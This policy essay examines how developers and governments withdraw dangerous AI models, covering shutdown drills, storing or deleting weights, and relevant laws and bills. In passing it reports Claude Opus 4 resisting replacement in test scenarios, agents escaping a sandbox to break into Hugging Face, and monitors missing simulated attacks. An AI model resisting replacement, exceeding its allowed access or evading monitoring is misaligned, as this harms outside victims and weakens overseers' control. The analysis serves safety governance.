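OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis* concludes from Fable 5 that developers should rehearse taking a model down as thoroughly as they rehearse releasing one. They could practise on a real service when they retire an old model. Customers already expect to lose it, so shutting it down on or after the announced date would not disrupt anyone unexpectedly.

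The rehearsal should begin with a hidden sign of trouble, such as a simulated attack in the records of a test account. If it began with an order to shut down, it would measure only the last 2 of the 200 hours. A small team plants the sign and starts timing. The staff on duty have to notice it, confirm it and find someone who can authorise a withdrawal while the chief executive is unavailable. They then withdraw the old model everywhere, while another team searches for anything still running. Some planted signs should be harmless, so that staff can't succeed by shutting down every time.

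Repeating the exercise is important, particularly for detection. Axios describes Anthropic's tests of the automated monitoring it used with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past the monitoring ten times. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and only eight were caught every time. A single run could not have distinguished the attacks that the monitoring sometimes missed from those it always missed.

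The developer should record at least these figures:

- the time each stage took, including the worst result over several rehearsals as well as the average
- the share of planted dangers that staff missed, and the share of harmless signs that they treated as real
- the slowest place to stop, and how long each outside partner took to respond
- the number of requests the model answered after the team had declared it withdrawn
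- the number of customers whose fallback failed, and the time needed to restore service

Governments need practice as well. For RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their most important needs was to find out who was behind the attack. In the July 2026 incident, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew this for days, so a joint rehearsal should measure how long a victim and a developer take to work out that they are investigating the same attack. It should also test how quickly a warning reaches senior officials. The Australian prime minister's office heard about OpenAI's email nine days after it reached the agency responsible for Medicare.

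## Keeping, isolating or deleting the weights

After a developer withdraws a model and checks that it is no longer running anywhere, the weights remain in storage, and anyone who obtains them can start the model again. The developer can leave the weights where they are, move them to machines with no outside connection, or delete every copy.

### Dangers that outlast a withdrawal

Stealing a frontier model costs far less than training one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into). RAND priced the computing power at less than half a cent for about 750 words, and an expert might infer the architecture from the weights.

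The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. The developer can't see what the thief does with the stolen copy and can't cut off access by closing an account.

Any estimate of the chance that a model's weights will be stolen is largely guesswork, because it is hard to know how often this happens. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Alper writes in the Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of hostile actors stealing weights are known. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for details of every known attempt.

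Employees are a separate problem because they may already have access to the weights. RAND's two lowest levels of security aren't designed to stop them, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached only the second level.

The developer's leaders might also put the model back into service too soon, because customers complain and the company loses revenue every day the model is offline. If the company is sold, the new owner may not feel bound by the previous owner's promises. Security measures can't stop these people from restoring the model, because they have the authority to order it.

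### What Anthropic's old deletion clause was for

Anthropic's former policy reserved deletion for weights that the company couldn't protect from theft. The policy let Anthropic "deploy or store" a model above a threshold only with the required protections, so the company could have had to delete a model that it had already withdrawn or never released.

This was mostly sound. If nobody can get at the weights, deleting them adds little to withdrawing the model, and a model that behaved dangerously in use may be the one researchers most need to study. But the clause didn't address the temptation to redeploy a model, which can exist however good the security is.

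Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. The standard does not cover governments that target the company specifically, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic left out those governments because it reasoned that a model at this level should not add much to the harm they could already do. It expected to require the stronger ASL-4 standard for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anyone writing a commitment can use the same principle and base the security required for a model on who would gain from stealing it.

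### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Its researchers consulted more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls, and encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers; a record of copies on the company's network |
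| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying difficult; several people approve sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

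SL3 is a reasonable minimum for a withdrawn dangerous model because it is the first level that protects against insiders. It would be enough for a model that mainly helps unskilled criminals. A model that could help a government build new weapons or break into another country's power grid needs SL4 or SL5.

These levels are a rough guide. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

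However, RAND assumed that developers must keep their models online for customers, which makes the weights hard to isolate, and a withdrawn model has no customers. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and serving customers means letting 100 gigabytes of text leave the data centre each day, an intruder who disguised the weights as ordinary answers could, in principle, get them all out in 20 days. A few investigators could work with a limit of 0.1 gigabytes a day, at which the same theft would take almost 55 years. Some of RAND's experts doubted that such limits are effective, but the limits are much easier to impose on a model that hardly anyone uses.

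### Reasons to keep the weights

Records of a model's outputs show what it did, but to find out why, researchers usually have to run the model again, changing one detail of the situation at a time or examining the model's internal workings. When Claude models broke into real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, an obvious question was whether they would have stopped if they had known the systems were real. Researchers couldn't test this if the models had been deleted.

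The developer can also use the weights to build and test new safeguards. A new classifier may block a jailbreak found in the developer's records, but the developer needs the original model to see whether a slightly different jailbreak still gets dangerous help. An older model is only a partial substitute, because it may not be able to give that help.

Courts may also need the weights. Someone harmed by a model could want an independent expert to test whether it does the same thing again. If the developer has deleted the weights, the expert can't run that test, and the developer loses the chance to show that a customer's own software was at fault. A judge might also suspect the developer of destroying evidence.

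The alarm may also be false. In the earlier example, a single confirmation left only a 27% chance that the reported danger was real. A developer that deleted models at that stage would destroy nearly three harmless ones for each dangerous one. Anthropic could bring Fable 5 back after 18 days only because it had kept the weights.

A final reason to keep the weights is that a model might have interests of its own. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) calls this the most speculative of its reasons for keeping old models. A stored model isn't running, so storage would protect the possibility of running it again, and an isolated copy protects that as well as a connected one. The argument therefore counts against deletion but not against isolation, and even people who take it seriously could accept deletion to prevent many deaths.

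### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as the company does and has no exception for models found to be dangerous. It doesn't cover models that Anthropic neither releases nor uses much internally, such as abandoned test versions.

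Anthropic's old deletion clause was still in force at the time. For sixteen weeks, until the new policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the company had promised both to keep the weights of all released models and to delete any it could not secure. Anthropic did not specify in the announcement which promise would take priority. Dropping the deletion clause removed the contradiction, but the remaining promise, taken literally, obliges Anthropic to keep even weights it cannot protect.

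A company can preserve a model without offering it to anyone. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and it has not promised to do the same for every model. It could therefore store a dangerous model's weights without offering access to the model and still keep its commitments.

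Anthropic argues for preserving weights partly on safety grounds. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and took harmful actions when it had no other way to avoid being replaced. Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to act this way if their weights will be kept. By this reasoning, a developer that deletes only the models it catches misbehaving would give misbehaving models a stronger reason to hide what they are doing.

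Haggstrom rejects this argument in *On model weight preservation*. He thinks that if people have to choose their policies to avoid provoking an AI system, they should not have deployed it. That is a good objection to deploying the model, but it is less helpful to a developer that has already deployed it and now has to withdraw it. Such a developer loses little by isolating the weights instead of deleting them.

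His main objection to the promise is stronger. Companies' pre-release tests miss things, and people have kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release. Haggstrom imagines that a released model turns out to be extremely good at building biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. Keeping its weights might then be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out. Since he finds this situation plausible, he concludes that Anthropic should not have made the promise. But he does not consider different ways of storing the weights. His argument is very strong against leaving them on a connected network but weaker against storing them offline.

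Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve weights holds only while the company exists, and suggests arranging for others to take over the weights if it closes. Without such an arrangement, a failing company's servers might pass to a liquidator who doesn't know what is on them. If the model is dangerous, the new custodian's security would matter more than keeping the archive going.

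### A legal duty to preserve

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would forbid developers from deleting a model's weights after an emergency order, when deletion can be especially tempting. Developers would also have to preserve the automatic records of how the system ran. The bill makes no exception for weights that a developer can't secure, and it sets no end date for these duties.

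A model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights is one event that could lead to an order. The developer would then have good reason to think its storage had failed, and Anthropic's old clause might have called for deletion. A developer that had promised to delete weights automatically could have to break either the promise or the law. If it deleted them just before the order arrived, it might comply with the wording of the bill but still destroy what investigators needed.

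In most cases the developer could satisfy both concerns by keeping an encrypted copy of the weights in a vault, because the bill doesn't specify where the weights must be stored. The conflict is unavoidable only if no storage is safe enough. Congress could address that case by letting officials take custody of the weights or approve their deletion. In the meantime, any promise to delete should make an exception for legal duties to preserve evidence.

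### Isolation as the middle course

Isolation means keeping the weights on equipment with no connection to outside networks. In its simplest form, the developer encrypts one copy, puts it on a disconnected drive, locks the drive in a guarded vault and deletes all the other copies. Nobody can run the model in the vault, so investigators who need to run it take the drive to an isolated set of machines and return it afterwards.

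*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger version. The draft standard, from a nonprofit task force that worked with security staff from frontier developers, requires developers to keep the weights in "enclaves". Each enclave is inside a single building, and its machines run only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave, so staff must carry larger transfers out on encrypted drives. Two people must approve critical operations.

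The task force wants developers to be able to reach this standard by 2028 or 2029, which is too late for a company that discovers a dangerous model next month. But much of the preparation is for training and running models securely, which requires special buildings and chips. A developer can store the weights on an encrypted drive in a vault much sooner, and wait to run the model until it has a suitable place to do so.

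Isolation has weaknesses. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect a model's outputs as well as its weights, because others can use the outputs to train an imitation. An investigator could also leave with a dangerous recipe written in a notebook. The draft covers attacks by foreign governments in detail. It has no measures specifically for AI systems that try to copy themselves, although many of the same defences should help.

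Executives could also reopen the vault. The developer can guard against this by splitting the decryption key between itself and an outside custodian, so that neither can restore the model alone. A commenter on Haggstrom's post suggested another protection, which is to let researchers study the dangerous model offline for a fixed period and then delete it. A deletion date is a good default because somebody has to justify keeping the weights longer. Without one, the weights may stay in the vault only because nobody has reviewed the decision.

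### Finding and destroying every copy

A developer that isolates a model has to do nearly all the same work as one that deletes it, because securing one copy is pointless if another remains on an office server. RAND likewise notes that one less secure copy can defeat otherwise excellent protection.

The copies on the machines that served customers are the easiest to find. The developer must also search its backups, including any held by a separate team or an outside company, and get cloud partners to remove theirs. Researchers may have made copies for experiments. According to *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though companies will probably confine them to data centres in future.

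Engineers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a fault. A checkpoint saved near the end may be almost as dangerous as the finished model. Some fine-tuned versions are complete models with their own weights, and the developer has to delete these too. Others are small files that are useless without the original model, but the developer should check whether they would work with a surviving checkpoint.

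Even careful deletion may not be enough if there are many copies of the weights. If a developer has 40 copies, each with an independent 99% chance of being found and destroyed, there is a 33% chance that at least one survives. The best remedy is to keep fewer copies from the start. With five, the chance falls to about 5%.

Encryption can make deletion easier. If every stored copy of the weights is encrypted, the developer can make them all unreadable by destroying the keys, even copies it has lost track of. This fails if somebody saved an unencrypted copy or backed up a key.

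### Checking that the weights are gone

No test can show that nobody has a copy of a model, so an inspector can only make a surviving copy less likely. The inspector should start with a record, kept since training, of every copy and everyone who could have made one. Two people from outside the team can then watch the keys and drives being destroyed, and search storage systems for files that match the weights in size or contents. The search should include a sample of machines that the developer hasn't listed, because the developer may have forgotten some.

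Under the AI Kill Switch Act, after a developer confirmed that it had carried out an emergency order, officials would have to verify this through an audit, the system's records, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. The same methods could help to verify a deletion, although they work better for a shutdown, which leaves signs such as idle machines. A developer that deletes weights voluntarily should arrange an outside inspection itself, so that the public doesn't have to rely on its word alone.

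### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

American companies have already had to delete models on a regulator's orders. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy the personal data it had collected and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part," from that data (quoted in Locke Lord, 2024). According to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, an FTC commissioner later called this kind of remedy a "course correction" because the agency had previously let some violators keep such technology.

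The best-documented case is Everalbum, which had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. Mintz (2024) reports that the FTC gave the company 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with improperly collected data. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, told the FTC that it had deleted them. The case shows that a company can carry out such an order, although the evidence is the company's own report. Mintz goes further and treats the case as proof that the orders work.

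Similar orders followed against other companies, including Edmodo, Ring and Rite Aid. The companies probably destroyed fewer models than the number of orders suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) suggests that the FTC may include model deletion as a standard penalty even when models aren't the real issue. Its example is a settlement with the owners of Kurbo over children's data.

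These cases are an imperfect precedent for a dangerous frontier model. The FTC mainly wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had, so a 90-day deadline did little harm. If thieves were trying to steal a model, 90 days would be far too long. The models in the FTC cases were also much smaller and cheaper than today's frontier models.

The phrase "in whole or in part" usefully covers checkpoints and fine-tuned versions without listing them, but in a developer's own promise it could cover too much. Developers often use one model's outputs to help train the next, so a literal reading might require a company to delete every later model, including safe ones. A better clause would cover any version that retains the dangerous ability.

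### Deleting the weights leaves the means to rebuild them

A developer that deletes a model still has the training data, the code and the staff who made it. A LexBlog post on the Everalbum order predicted that large companies could rebuild a deleted model from new data within days or weeks. A frontier model would take longer and cost far more, but its developer has already solved the hardest problems.

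Deleting the code and data as well wouldn't fully prevent this. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, explain that the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that a few lines of code or a short conversation can pass some of it on. The developer could also no longer investigate whether something in the data caused the danger, and might be unable to maintain its safe models.

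Deleting the weights still helps protect against theft. While the weights exist, a thief who gains access needs only to copy some files. Once they are deleted, someone who steals the code and data must still pay for a training run and make it work, which few criminals could do. Deletion protects much less against the developer itself and against governments with large data centres.

Anthropic's old policy partly dealt with the risk of rebuilding a dangerous model. If a model needed ASL-3 security that the company didn't yet have, the company would not train any other model of equal or greater ability. It would monitor models during training and pause if one became comparable. Any promise to delete a model needs a similar rule, because otherwise the developer could delete the weights and train an equally dangerous model within months.

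### A worked example

Suppose that a withdrawn model on ordinary company servers has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, and that a theft would cause $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If isolating the model cuts the chance of theft to 0.1%, the expected harm falls to $20 million a year. Suppose also that the weights are worth $100 million a year to society because they can be used for research and as evidence, and might be redeployed.

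| Option (invented figures, per year) | Expected harm from theft | Value of keeping the weights | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary storage | $200 million | $100 million | Loss of $100 million |
| Isolation | $20 million | $100 million | Gain of $80 million |
| Deletion | None | None | Zero |

The developer should isolate the weights if it can do so for less than $80 million a year, and otherwise delete them. Ordinary storage would be justified only if the chance of theft were below 0.5%. The figures in the table are for complete deletion; a forgotten copy would leave some of the risk.

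The developer may still gain more from ordinary storage. Suppose it receives all the benefit of keeping the weights but, as in the earlier example, bears only 10% of any harm. It then gains a net $80 million a year from ordinary storage, and $98 million from isolation before paying for the vault and guards. If these cost more than $18 million a year, the developer gains more by leaving the weights on its ordinary servers, although society loses $100 million a year as a result. A commitment should therefore specify how the developer will store the weights, as well as whether it will keep them.

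The best choice also changes over time. Researchers learn most in the first months, so suppose the value of keeping the weights halves each year, from $100 million to $50 million, $25 million and then $12.5 million. In the fourth year, that value is less than the $20 million of expected harm, so the developer should delete the weights. If other models have the same ability by then, a theft would do less additional harm, so the developer could reasonably wait longer. An annual review can account for both changes.

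Small risks also add up under a promise with no end date. Over 30 years, a 0.1% yearly chance of theft becomes a 3% chance, and a 1% yearly chance becomes 26%. These figures assume that attackers don't improve, which is unlikely when AI systems are rapidly getting better at hacking.

The least reliable number in the example is the chance of theft under isolation, because nobody has the experience to estimate it well. If it were 0.5%, isolation would only break even, without counting the cost of the vault. Developers should therefore not treat a narrow result as decisive, and should ask someone outside the company to make the estimate.

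### When keeping the weights is unacceptable

The developer should delete the weights if human or AI attackers are close to reaching them and there isn't time to disconnect or move the weights. If a thief already has a complete copy, deleting the developer's copy can't prevent the theft, and defenders may need it to learn what the stolen model can do. The developer should then isolate its copy.

Keeping the weights is also unacceptable if the best available isolation would not stop the people who would gain most from stealing them. For example, if a model would give a hostile government a new kind of weapon, storage that keeps out only criminals is inadequate. Before deleting the weights, the developer should spend no more than a few days finding out whether a government or another company can store them more securely.

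Some models may be too dangerous to keep even in a very good vault. In the worked example, with a 0.1% yearly chance of theft, deletion is the better choice if a theft would cause more than $100 billion of harm. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would easily exceed that figure. Its developer should keep the weights only for an exceptional reason, such as urgent work on a defence that researchers can't develop any other way, and should delete them when that work ends.

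A company that is closing, or that no longer has the money or staff to guard the stored weights, should delete them if it can't find a custodian who meets the same security standard. It should do this while it still employs people who know where all the copies are.

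## What governments can order and what the law asks of developers

A government may be able to make a developer withdraw a model even if the developer has not promised to. As of 4 December 2026, few laws give officials this power directly, though the European Union has one that does. In the United States, the Trump administration used export controls for this purpose in June, and Congress is considering a bill that would create a specific power to order withdrawals. American state laws mostly require developers to publish their plans and report incidents, but California's can make a company's voluntary promise enforceable.

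### The European Union's power to have a model recalled

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026.

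The Commission can act before a model has hurt anyone, where this is "necessary and appropriate". Before it requests measures to reduce a risk, it needs an evaluation that raises serious concern about a systemic risk, which roughly means a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawal, although the EU principle of proportionality should stop the Commission from removing a model over a minor fault. The Commission can also talk to the provider first and make any commitments the provider offers binding. The power to fine is four months old, so it is unclear how much evidence the Commission will want in practice.

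The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Withdrawing a system means stopping further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from customers, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, the Commission would have to request a recall to end existing customers' access.

The power covers only the EU market. A developer could comply by cutting off its European customers, which would protect them from a model that misbehaves while working for them. But the cutoff would do little to stop criminals in other countries from using a jailbreak to attack European hospitals.

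The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, signatories go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, signatories promise to take steps that include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, as necessary. This plainly covers models already on sale, which the Seoul commitments left unclear. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges when withdrawal is necessary, and the Code sets no deadline for withdrawal.

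The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A signatory has two days to file a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July 2026. If that attack was a serious breach under the Code, the first report was due by 25 July.

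### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. The California Governor's Office (2026) describes it as the first state law of its kind and says other states have since modelled laws on it. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they will respond to critical safety incidents. They must also report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

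California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that breaks a withdrawal promise in its framework would therefore violate the law. SB 53 doesn't let any official order a withdrawal.

The attorney general could enforce a withdrawal clause much more easily if it were in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework than if it were in the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could still change the framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer in the earlier invented example was $0.8 billion better off if it kept a dangerous model on sale, so a $1 million fine would not change its decision. A public finding that it had broken the law might.

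The July break-in probably doesn't fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident well. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so this exclusion might not have applied if the agents had deceived OpenAI.

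New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to the California law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court might have applied that rule to a model already on sale, but the final law omits the rule.

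### Export controls as a substitute for a shutdown law

The June order against Anthropic relied on laws that Congress wrote mainly to keep goods and technology from foreign rivals. The government did not publish the order's legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely used the Export Administration Regulations, which cover intangible technology as well as physical goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without consulting the public, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but the June order was the first time it enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

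Rozenshtein finds this basis plausible, but how well it works depends on what the government was controlling. Model weights are the clearest case because they are technology in the ordinary sense. But customers never hold the weights, so a control on them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company might have needed to fix the problem.

The government could instead have treated particular outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology. This could justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop those outputs, the point the two sides disputed.

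The third possibility is that using the model remotely is itself an export. Rozenshtein doubts this, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to decide the question.

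Even if the order was lawful, no published standard governed it. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". A developer couldn't look up how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a restriction, what evidence officials needed or what would end the restriction. A Cato Institute (2026) commentary argues that the order failed basic requirements of the rule of law, including that people should know the rules that apply to them and that rules should apply to future conduct.

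The EFF, a digital rights group, believes that export controls are especially open to abuse when officials impose them without clear and fair standards, though it accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government resorts to emergency controls and private pressure because it has no standard way to assess a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies.

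These critics largely agree despite their different politics, which makes the criticism more persuasive. The government's best answer is that it had to act quickly on a threat that no law had anticipated. That could excuse using a poorly suited law once, but the government could send another such letter at any time. Its general policy is also hard to reconcile with the June order. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release. Three days after releasing Fable 5, which required no licence, Anthropic needed a licence to keep serving foreigners.

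### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the government a dedicated power. The bill, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others, through an API, a hosted service or something similar, and that together with their affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Companies that build products on somebody else's model could be covered too. A developer that only publishes weights for download probably would not be, and the bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through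 the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring companies to maintain four abilities:

- stopping inference
- ending users' access
- suspending particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shutting down the technology

The bill doesn't define shutting down or distinguish it from stopping inference. It also sets no time limit for any of the four actions, so a company that needed a week to stop its model might still comply unless the Secretary's rules added one.

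The bill would require companies to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds. The first is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down, and the wording is broad enough to include interference by an employee. The second is unintended conduct by the technology that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The third is the technology hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

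After an incident, the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, including any of the four steps above. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating records, and tell users about the order as far as it could. It would also have to confirm that it had complied, and officials would check this.

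The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This process is much clearer than the one Anthropic had in June. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, so a company that had fixed its model could still have to persuade the official who issued the order to lift it.

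The maximum civil penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with the minimum $500 million of revenue would owe a year's revenue after violating the emergency provisions for 25 days. But a model that earned $20 billion a year would bring in about $55 million a day, so its developer could pay the fine and still gain by keeping the model running. The Attorney General could also sue, and a court order would probably be the more serious threat to a company that size.

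### Whether a finding of danger would be enough

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The phrase "credible risk" appears in a list of things the Secretary must consider when writing the rules. The list includes a graduated set of responses, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. The Secretary could therefore require companies to be able to respond to a credible risk, but couldn't issue an emergency order because of a credible risk alone.

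Suppose an outside tester shows that a released model can design a dangerous pathogen, and nobody has yet used it to do so. This would be among the most serious findings about a model, but it wouldn't fit any of the four kinds of incident, because the model has not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything, pursued an unintended goal or caused any deaths.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the government's "awkward" use of export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the same announcement, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill may not cover a case like Fable 5, where Amazon had reported a jailbreak,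 not an incident with victims. The bill's examples of lost control include a model altering its safety restrictions without permission, but applying this to a jailbreak is a strained reading, since the user gets around the restrictions. An administration worried about another Fable 5 might well go back to export controls.

The bill is too broad in how it treats a model's own behaviour. Its main definition covers the pursuit of an unintended goal even when no harm results, so it would include an agent that ignored an instruction and rearranged somebody's calendar. The duty to act proportionately should prevent a shutdown in that case, but officials would still have power over trivial misbehaviour and none over a confirmed ability to make a weapon. Congress could correct both problems by counting unintended behaviour only when it has serious consequences or a real prospect of them, and by allowing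 a short, renewable suspension when an independent tester confirms a severe danger.

### Whether the July break-in would count

The bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The exclusion is generally sensible, because developers would otherwise have to report every bad result from tests designed to produce them. But it might also exempt the best-known recent incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", and asks whether the bill would cover such a case.

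The best argument that it would is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment". Hugging Face's production systems were not part of OpenAI's environment, and OpenAI didn't control them. On this view, the agents left the test when they left the sandbox, the sealed-off set of machines meant to contain them, so nothing they did afterwards was part of testing.

OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, then other structured testing must include some done outside one. The agents were still carrying out their assigned evaluation when they attacked. OpenAI might add that it had told them to pursue exploitation, so their goal wasn't entirely unintended, though it hadn't intended them to attack another company.

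Whether the bill applies would also depend on which model was involved, because it covers companies that offer "such technology" to others and earn revenue from it. One of the models in the break-in was unreleased, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the GPT-5.6 Sol model that escaped as "pre-release" too. A court might treat a company's models as one technology, or it might apply the revenue test to each model separately. An unreleased model could never meet the test if it were applied separately.

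The break-in should count, because Hugging Face was a victim even though the attack started in a test. But a company could make a reasonable case that it doesn't. The drafters almost certainly did not have this incident in mind, since the bill's text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. The U.S. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion whenever a system under test reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part, and by covering models that a company uses only internally. These changes would also cover Anthropic's accidental break-ins and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal.

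### Where the other proposals stand

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. If it doesn't pass in time, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where its chances may improve. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Moran will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety. Lieu will hold the fourth-highest position among House Democrats. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas a final law should include, and Trump opposes measures that he thinks would slow the industry.

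The main rival proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which deals with transparency, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in these areas. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has outlined a revision that would displace only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-sponsor hasn't agreed to it. A federal law could remove the state's authority to enforce a company's promise under SB 53.

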